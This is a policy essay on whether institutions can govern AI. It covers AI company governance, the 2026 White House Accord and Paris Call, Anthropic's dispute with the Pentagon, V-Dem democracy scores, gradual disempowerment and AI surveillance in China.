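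In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days with a mostly new board. The old board had the legal right to remove him, but it couldn't run a company whose staff and main backer wanted him back. Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a comparable conflict, so we don't know whether it would win one.

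Outside raters give the companies mediocre marks. In the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, experts recruited by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control over AI. The institute wants slower development, and its experts relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. The grades also predate the cyber incidents of 2026. They are useful for comparing companies, but they can't show whether any company is safe enough.

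### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

After those incidents, political leaders asked the companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

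- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

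The accord did not include dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date without an outside assessment of any of its models.

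The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The signatories did agree that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

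The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under public standards and regulators who can punish them. AI auditors have little such oversight so far.

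Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, because the 2026 break-ins happened at several companies and each could have learned from the others sooner.

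| Arrangement | Is it binding on companies? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The EU AI Office, which can impose fines |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |
| British testing agreements | No statutory duty to take part | The AI Security Institute, if a company gives it access |
| American order on reviewing models | No | Federal agencies, if a company takes part |
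| White House Accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies, and the companies' own boards |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Governments also buy AI, and they may want fewer restrictions on it than its makers do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

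The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers.

Anthropic won the first case in late August 2026, when a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

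On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk covered by law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The two rulings concern different laws, so the earlier one did not protect the company from this one. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House Accord.

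Each side had a reasonable argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's trustees. A defence department can't easily plan operations that depend on a supplier that might object to some of them, and most people would not want private companies deciding how a democracy defends itself.

But "all lawful purposes" excludes only what the law already prohibits. If the law permits a kind of surveillance that legislators never imagined at such a scale, a supplier's refusal may be the only immediate obstacle. This is another example of the pacing problem, and Anthropic's terms would have given Congress time to decide. Law-following AI would not have settled this dispute, because both sides apparently accepted that Claude should stay within the law. They disagreed about whether a company could add its own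 limits.

The dispute also tests Forethought's proposal to write limits into contracts with governments. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for insisting on its terms, and it can buy from competitors that demand fewer limits. Contractual limits would be much stronger if all the leading suppliers insisted on them, or if Congress made them law.

The courts worked as a check in that a company challenged the armed forces and won at least one of its two cases. But the litigation moved slowly compared with the technology. Researchers use national democracy scores to measure whether American institutions are weakening overall, which is a separate question.

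### Can regulators learn without deployment?

Some people oppose waiting for better regulators because they think regulators become capable only by dealing with technology that people are using. The American Academy of Actuaries sets out the case for letting a technology mature before writing rules, which is that hard evidence about its risks appears only after it has gained a reasonable share of the market, and that regulating too soon could stifle development. Gans's point about learning by use supports the same conclusion.

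Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 supports this view, because the two models prompted more action in a few months than warnings had in a year. According to the Institute for Progress, the government had heard for more than a year that models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks on their own, yet it was largely unprepared when these two arrived. In the days after the release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. By the end of June, Trump had signed the review order and Obernolte had proposed five times the funding in his own bill.

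However, regulators can act and still lack the capacity to govern. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. In November, the testing centre still had its $10 million and no permanent leader. A regulator can learn from a system only if it can examine the system and has people who understand what they find, so it needs some staff, money and legal power first.

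A regulator doesn't always have to wait for a public release, either. The British institute learned much of what it knows by testing models, some of them before release. Testing before release works best for dangers that depend mainly on what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, and less well for harms that depend on how millions of people behave, as with Grok's images. For those harms, companies could start by releasing a model to a few thousand users and expand access as the results came in. This would teach regulators something without exposing everyone.

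The case for learning from deployment is weakest where mistakes are permanent. A regulator that sees a chatbot causing harm can order the company to change it, then use what it learned to write better rules. If the same model has open weights, the regulator may learn just as much but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

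## Are the states that lead in AI becoming less accountable?

A well-staffed regulator can do little about a president who ignores it or wants to use AI against opponents. Only legislatures, courts, the press and voters can restrain a head of government. The largest research project that measures democracy found that these checks weakened sharply in 2025 in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Britain's score has fallen more slowly, and China's was already close to the bottom of the scale. In November 2026, American voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party.

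### How V-Dem scores a country

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to judge matters that can't be settled by looking up the law, such as whether a legislature investigates the executive in practice. Usually five experts answer each of these questions for each country and year. Most answers are on a scale from 0 to 4.

Some experts mark more harshly than others. To correct for this, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and some rate the same imaginary cases. A statistical model uses the overlaps to estimate how reliable each expert is and how strictly they use the scale, and weights their answers accordingly. Every score comes with a range that, according to the model, has a 68% chance of containing the true value. V-Dem counts a change as significant only if the ranges before and after it do not overlap.

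The Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two scores. The electoral score covers clean elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials hold power, and freedom of association and expression. The liberal score covers the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive, together with civil liberties and equality before the law. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula. If *E* is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585 and *L* is the liberal score, then

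index = (*E* + *L*)/4 + *EL*/2

The second term rewards countries for having both. A country with perfect elections and no other checks would score only 0.25.

The index leaves out public participation, the quality of political debate and social equality, which V-Dem measures separately. It is also a poor measure of competence, as it ranks Singapore 87th even though the country's civil service has a reputation for efficiency. The index mainly measures how far a national government as a whole is accountable and bound by rules, and does not score individual police forces, ministries or companies.

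### The United States, Britain and China

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in democratic backsliding, or autocratization, at the end of 2025. That is fewer than the record of 50 in 2021, but the 44 include several very large countries and hold 41% of the world's population, the highest share yet. Only 18 countries, with 5% of the world's population, are becoming more democratic.

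The American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, a drop of 24%, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. There is no larger one-year fall in V-Dem's American data, which go back to 1789. Since 2000, only six falls anywhere have been larger, and all six involved coups.

V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy, the highest category. The margin of error is wide enough that the country might still be a liberal democracy. Its rank is also uncertain, because the range around its score runs from about 0.52 to 0.62, and countries with scores in that range rank from 42nd to 61st.

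The parts of the American score did not fall equally. The earlier figures in this table are from 2023 or 2024.

| Component | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative checks on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial checks on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

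Legislative checks on the US executive are at their lowest level in over a century. On a scale from 0 to 4, the score for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 between 2023 and 2025, and the score for oversight of the executive more generally fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question even illegal acts by the executive. They report that the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. President Trump also fired the independent inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse, in 17 or more agencies.

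Applying the formula to the published scores attributes only about half of the fall in the American index to weaker checks and civil rights. The rest comes from the electoral score, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.74 mainly because of attacks on the media and on critics of the government. The way Americans vote did not affect the 2025 figure, because experts reassess elections only in election years.

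Britain ranks 30th with a score of 0.69, and it joined V-Dem's list of backsliding countries only in the 2026 report. Its score has declined since 2020 mostly because freedom of expression and media freedom have fallen to their lowest levels in decades. But its liberal score is 0.90, compared with 0.75 in the United States, so British ministers still face much stronger checks from Parliament and the courts than the American executive does from Congress and the courts.

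China ranks 171st with a score of 0.04, which has not changed significantly in ten years. It cannot join the list of backsliding countries, because that requires a loss of 0.1 points on the electoral index and China has only 0.07 to lose. The index is therefore almost useless for tracking whether Chinese leaders are becoming even less accountable.

Some countries that supply the AI industry are doing better. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, ranks 29th. The Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them, ranks 18th. Both are still liberal democracies and neither is on the list, so courts and legislatures can restrain some of the governments that hold the leverage over computing power Carlsmith describes.

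### Could the experts be wrong?

Alarming news may influence how experts rate democracies. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, therefore looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well ruling parties do in elections. If leaders around the world were tilting elections in their own favour, ruling parties should be winning more often. The study found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

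Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between their results and the experts' ratings. Experts may have become more pessimistic as talk of backsliding spread, in which case some of the decline is imaginary. Or the decline may be real, but simple counts don't capture it because leaders have turned to subtler methods.

Researchers who produce the ratings mostly defend the second explanation. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) answered for Freedom House, an American organisation that had recorded 17 consecutive years of global decline. Freedom House rates civil liberties as well as electoral competition, and Gorokhovskaia thinks this wider range of indicators explains the difference. A count of murdered journalists, for example, would miss a broadcaster that drops a story to keep its licence. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic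 Backsliding* (2024), a reply by V-Dem researchers, describes a constant trade-off between covering the whole concept of democracy and limiting bias. In its guide, the university consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) accepts both that judgement leaves more room for bias and that harder data can miss important kinds of erosion.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used only easily observed facts to predict the scores that experts would give. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less steeply than some of the published ones. This suggests that the global decline is real but some ratings exaggerate it.

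V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to describe the trend. Four of its five principal investigators argue in a commentary at the back of the 2026 report that some of the report's conclusions are overstated and its language inflated. They point out that the average country's score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The fifth, Staffan Lindberg, edited the report, which emphasises averages weighted by population. By that measure, democracy is back to its 1978 level, while the unweighted country average is back to its 1995 level. More than half of the 3.4 billion people in backsliding countries live in India or the United States, so weighting by population makes a large difference.

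This argument is mainly about the world as a whole and does little to weaken the American result. The four critics call the fall in the American score "the big story" of the year. Little and Meng (2024), writing before Trump's second term began, agree in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that at least some countries are backsliding.

In Bright Line Watch's surveys of American political scientists, the average rating of American democracy also fell, from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 the following February. These ratings are also expert opinions and may share the same bias. Counts of orders and laws are harder to dismiss. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his entire first term, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

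The fall in legislative checks is probably due in part to party loyalty, since the president's own party controls both houses of Congress. But one party has controlled the presidency and Congress many times in the past century, and V-Dem's experts gave none of those years a score this low. If party loyalty is a large part of the cause, though, legislative checks should recover quickly once the other party wins.

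### How often do countries recover?

Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of backsliding episodes in the current global wave have ended in a reversal, most of them around the end of the first electoral cycle. Reversals usually involve courts, legislatures and election authorities that still work, along with a united opposition, independent media and sustained peaceful protest.

Early action matters because democracies that start to backslide often collapse. Of the 44 countries now on the list, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. This is compatible with the 70% figure because some countries recover only after their democracy has broken down.

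Mauritius recovered quickly. Its government censored the media and tapped journalists' phones, and by 2023 V-Dem classed the country as a borderline autocracy. The government lost the 2024 election, and a year later Mauritius was a democracy again. South Korea was on last year's list of backsliding countries, but it stopped its president's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024 and now ranks 22nd.

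Poland has found recovery harder. A new coalition took office after the 2023 election and began to undo its predecessor's control of state institutions, but in 2025 the country's score was still below its 2015 level. Zambia elected a new president in 2021 and was a democracy again by 2022, but his government then also attacked the media and civil liberties, and by 2025 the country was again classed as a borderline autocracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that many apparent recoveries are similarly short-lived.

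The United States' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, recovered to 0.79 by 2023, and then fell further than before. A better score in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the problem was over.

Several observers doubted that the midterm elections of November 2026 would be fair. The Justice Department had asked nearly every state for election records and voter lists, and sued the 24 that refused. Trump had tried to change voting rules by executive order, though courts blocked many of the provisions. Lindberg called the midterms "a critical test" in V-Dem's summary of the report. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned that a bill before the Senate could keep millions of eligible voters from voting by requiring them to show documents proving their citizenship when they register.

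*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. A president who had gathered unusual power could not stop voters from giving Congress to his opponents, which is strong evidence that elections still work as a check. The result doesn't prove that every eligible person could vote, and V-Dem's experts have yet to score the election.

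The new majority will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to pass the president's budget, but it will rarely have the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's vetoes. Congress's control over spending may also be weaker than it used to be if the administration keeps cancelling spending that Congress has approved. Legislative checks will probably score higher for 2027, but the change of majority won't by itself bring back the dismissed inspectors and departed officials.

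In the election, voters judged the government much more than AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

### What the scores mean for AI

A national score can separate extreme cases. Britain ranks 30th and Russia 162nd, which fits the very different legal recourse that Thompson and Glukhin had after facial recognition led the police to them. For countries with closer scores, the score is a weak guide to how a particular body will use AI. Anthropic persuaded a federal judge to strike down one of the Pentagon's designations against it after the American score had fallen. The drop also didn't change the powers of Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation.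 Knowing which laws bind a police force and who can sue it is more useful for predicting what it will do with a camera network.

The score is more informative about misuse by a head of government, which nonplus considers the largest part of the risk that a few people seize power with AI. If a president ordered an agency to use AI against political opponents, the people most likely to find out would be inspectors general, congressional investigators and career officials. In the United States, all three were weaker by the end of 2025. Nord and colleagues say the administration removed senior people at the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the FBI who were not personally loyal to Trump. More than 300,000 federal employees left the government that year, although many left because of mass layoffs and voluntary departure offers rather than loyalty tests.

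They also describe a presidential memorandum of September 2025 that authorises federal agencies to target people and organisations for views such as being "anti-capitalist". They don't connect it to AI, but a government could use this kind of power much more widely with the cheap AI labour Forethought warns about. A law-following AI might help if the courts had upheld the memorandum.

Forethought's proposal to keep legislators informed about AI models depends on the same checks. In 2025, its warnings would have gone to a Congress that V-Dem's experts thought unlikely to act on them. From January, the same information should reach committee chairs with a political reason to ask questions. A single election can therefore greatly change the value of a safeguard, even if its wording and the AI systems stay the same.

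Backsliding has usually been slow compared with AI development. Hungary took about four years, Serbia eight, and India and Turkey about ten to decline as much as the United States did at the start of Trump's second term. At the current rate, companies could have replaced their AI models many times during those declines. In the American case, the two speeds are similar. Legislative checks fell 29% in 12 months, while the development path in Gan's main scenario takes 18 months. Congress could stop investigating the president while a company is still doing that work.

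Elections may also come too late. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and the president every four, so all 18 months could fall between elections.

Official scores arrive even later. V-Dem published its figures for 2025 in March 2026, about 14 months after Trump returned to office. Britain's decline began after 2020, but its yearly losses were so small that they didn't add up to enough to put it on the list until the 2026 report. An index this slow can show that checks have weakened over several years, but anyone who used it to decide when to release the next AI model would be relying on information several models out of date.

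## Would more time make institutions better, or does AI change them first?

A pause in capability development wouldn't stop police forces, ministries and employers from adopting the AI that already exists, and that AI may change institutions faster than reformers can. Anyone who wants to delay AI until institutions are ready assumes that courts, regulators and legislatures will improve in the meantime. In the simplest version of this idea, they do so independently of AI.

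Suppose, using invented numbers, that reform improves a country's institutions by two points a year on some scale, while the spread of existing AI weakens them by one. After a five-year pause in developing new AI, the institutions would be five points better than before. If existing AI instead weakened them by three points a year, they would be five points worse after the same pause. Pausing might still be better than going ahead, because stronger AI could do even more damage, but it would not make the country readier for the next generation of AI.

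### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could weaken institutions even if nobody plots to seize power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Their argument begins with why governments and markets serve people at all.

People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also influence them by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that neglects schools and hospitals ends up with a weaker workforce and less tax, so even selfish rulers have some reason to look after the population. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

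AI could gradually remove institutions' incentive to serve people, even if each decision along the way is sensible. An employer who keeps paying people loses business to a competitor who switches to cheaper AI. As wages become a smaller share of income, households account for less of the spending, and companies have less reason to make what households want.

AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI did much of the work of officials and police, a strike or a tax revolt would do the government little harm. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, compares this to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources and so have less need of their citizens' work.

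Culture also changes if AI produces most of the news, songs and arguments people encounter, and even provides some of their companions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a link between culture and the economy, because people working with AI might produce work that departs from their own values yet still outcompete people who work alone.

Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI would help institutions pursue that reward more effectively. A news site that earns more when its readers are angry could use AI to test thousands of headlines an hour.

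Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media that favour lighter rules, and lighter rules make them richer. People who rely on AI for advice and companionship may vote to give it more freedom. The usual remedy, using one institution to restrain another, also becomes less reliable. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of employers, at a time when the state needs them least.

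*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process could end with people still numerous and prosperous but without any real influence over where civilisation is going. It adds that dependence on AI doesn't have to lead there, and that the loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining it.

Gradual disempowerment is a post-alignment risk, a danger that remains even if AI systems do what their operators want. It could happen even if every operator had good reasons for each decision.

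### Would people really lose control?

One reason for doubt is that people would still have votes and property. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies compete hard for their support, which shows that a government can serve people it doesn't need as workers. But pensioners' votes count only because elections go ahead and the losers leave office, and one reason losers leave is that officials and soldiers would refuse to help them stay. Nobody knows how long rulers would keep holding elections and leaving office when they lost if they no longer needed that help.

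The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. *Position* claims that most citizens of its examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little say in government. Norway also grew rich from oil and has remained one of the world's strongest democracies. It already had a powerful parliament and independent courts when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. If oil is any guide, having strong institutions in place before the money arrives matters most.

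People might also notice what was happening and stop it. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), they could notice a loss of economic or political power but not a loss of cultural power, because culture shapes what they want. Someone whose tastes and loyalties shifted under AI's influence would think they had changed their own mind. This is possible but very hard to test, since a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. In politics, at least, people are noticing, and the American midterms made strong AI legislation more likely.

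*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption, and for saying too little about the social systems they describe. The second criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues explain which way each pressure pushes but not how fast, which anyone deciding how long to pause needs to know. The first is not an argument against slowing down, because a pause is the kind of interruption the scenario leaves out.

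Gradual disempowerment is best treated as a serious possibility rather than a forecast. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist who studies a similar collapse of democratic institutions, calls it a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of AI's effect on political control come from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether autocracy and AI strengthen each other. They collected data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system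 that could cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more of this technology after unrest in their prefecture (a unit of local government). When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small real example of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, a state that needs fewer people to keep order.

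To check whether the police would have bought the systems anyway, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather on a particular day but has little to do with police budgets. They used a statistical procedure to choose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, such as thunder and visibility, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Unrest they could trace to the weather led to an even larger rise in purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

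It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect most trouble. The researchers compared how different places reacted to weather that tends to bring people out. Where police had already bought more facial recognition, the same weather was followed by less unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half if police had bought cameras to go with it. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference either, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of better-run local government.

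The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the researchers' controls included, the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 54%. The weather varied at random, but police purchases of AI did not, so other differences between the places where police had bought it and the places where they hadn't could explain part of the result. A fall in protests also doesn't mean that people had fewer grievances.

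The security contracts also changed the companies. Two years after its first contract with a security agency in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that other AI companies lost out.

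Unaccountable police can therefore speed up AI development as well as misuse its results. In this case institutions drove the technology, though they are usually described as trying to catch up with it. But Beraja and colleagues don't think that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### What happens in other countries

The same team then collected data on 1,636 international surveillance-AI deals from 2008 to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no decline in the quality of their elections.

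This doesn't prove that the imports caused the damage. A government that is cracking down will probably buy cameras, arrest journalists and pressure judges in the same year, and it might have made the arrests and pressured the judges without the cameras. But Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They estimated what would have happened in countries around the world without technology from the Chinese company Huawei, and found that the technology's effect on digital repression depended on the political institutions each country already had.

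Both studies suggest that surveillance technology mostly reinforces existing institutions. Their evidence about mature democracies is more limited than it might seem, because the trade data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and finding no damage to elections doesn't show whether police became harder to hold to account.

More recent evidence on general-purpose models consists largely of individual cases. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The users also asked it to write promotional material explaining how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests overseas. Better data are scarce, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression*, because the systems are secret and people targeted by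 a foreign government often take serious risks if they report it.

Surveillance has not ended protest even in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising, and that protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite heavy censorship. These protests are consistent with *AI-tocracy*, since there might have been even more without facial recognition, but they show that people with unpaid wages or demolished homes find ways to organise.

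Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps governments most in countries that are becoming authoritarian but lack China's dense network of neighbourhood committees and local party officials. China took decades to build that network, but another government can now buy a package that does much of the same job. Once that government has connected its cameras to a national identity database, a later one will find the system difficult to remove.

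A pause in building new models would do nothing about any of this, because the governments concerned already have what they need.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to control the state. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that is too weak an "absent Leviathan" and one that nobody can restrain a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries are in the corridor between the two. Because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, a country stays in the corridor only if both grow stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

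Countries can leave the corridor and return. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to rate the power of state and society in 12 countries over time. In its ratings, Britain and the United States are inside the corridor, China left after 1949, Iran left after 1979, and Chile left with its 1973 coup and began to return after 1990. These results mostly match the book *The Narrow Corridor*, but that is weak confirmation because the model had probably learned from the book or discussions of it.

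Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI as capable as human experts could make a state either too controlling or too weak to protect its people. A government could monitor everyone in real time and act on what it learned without asking officials who might object. But if powerful AI spreads to companies, criminals and private groups faster than to the state, these groups could organise, evade the law or attack on a scale that the police can't handle. People would then have less reason to obey the government.

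Technology has shifted this balance before. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factories strengthened democracy by bringing many workers together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social insurance and formal collective bargaining. By the same logic, AI that replaced large workforces would take away a source of popular power, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

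Nobody can say how wide the corridor is, so people can use it to justify giving the state more AI or less. It is still useful for showing that the overall speed of AI is not all that matters. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly will lose ground to bad actors, while one that adopts it too quickly, with too few safeguards, risks abusive surveillance. A ban on government AI alone would weaken the state relative to everyone else. A pause in frontier development would hold back both, though not equally if one has more existing AI to adopt.

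### Could AI help citizens check their governments?

Most people can't check what officials do because they lack the time and expertise. An AI system could read every contract a city council signs, explain a planning decision or draft an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Bullock and colleagues hope that representatives could use such systems to learn much more about what their constituents want than they do from an election every few years. They also think AI agents could make bargaining much easier. Hundreds of residents might negotiate with a nearby factory over its noise, whereas the law can currently only allow or forbid it.

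If this worked, slowing AI down would also slow an improvement in accountability. People who now have the least access to experts stand to gain the most.

However, finding wrongdoing is only part of holding someone to account. Bullock and colleagues describe an evaluation of a fraud-detection model in a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies the model identified as fake did not exist, but the department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Expertise doesn't help much if nobody has a duty to use it. Glukhin's legal arguments were good enough to win his case, but by then the court could no longer make Russia comply.

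Officials and companies will use AI too. A ministry could answer each AI-written complaint with an AI-written refusal, and a company could send a regulator thousands of pages of plausible objections. Citizens gain most from AI where the law already gives them a right to see records, a deadline for a reply and a judge who can overrule it. Easier access to expertise is therefore likely to make accountable governments more accountable, and to do much less elsewhere.

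### Which reforms could use a delay?

The value of extra time therefore differs between countries. Where courts and legislatures still restrain the government, researchers have found little damage to elections from imported surveillance AI, so a few more years with existing systems may do little harm. In autocracies and failing democracies, rulers can use those years to install and connect the systems they can already buy. A delay could still keep stronger systems from those rulers for longer, which matters a great deal, but it probably wouldn't improve their countries' institutions.

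Even in a healthy democracy, more time improves institutions only if somebody uses it to reform them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes governments that respond to visible crises while slower erosion continues. Washington's late reaction to AI hacking fits this pattern. A pause without a visible crisis could therefore produce very little reform.

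If ending a pause depended on particular reforms, AI companies would have a reason to lobby for them, but everyone would also be tempted to accept reforms that exist only on paper. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* reports on a study of six systems in use. The study uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures without real enforcement. Human review would be a symbolic safeguard if one official had to approve a thousand AI decisions a day.

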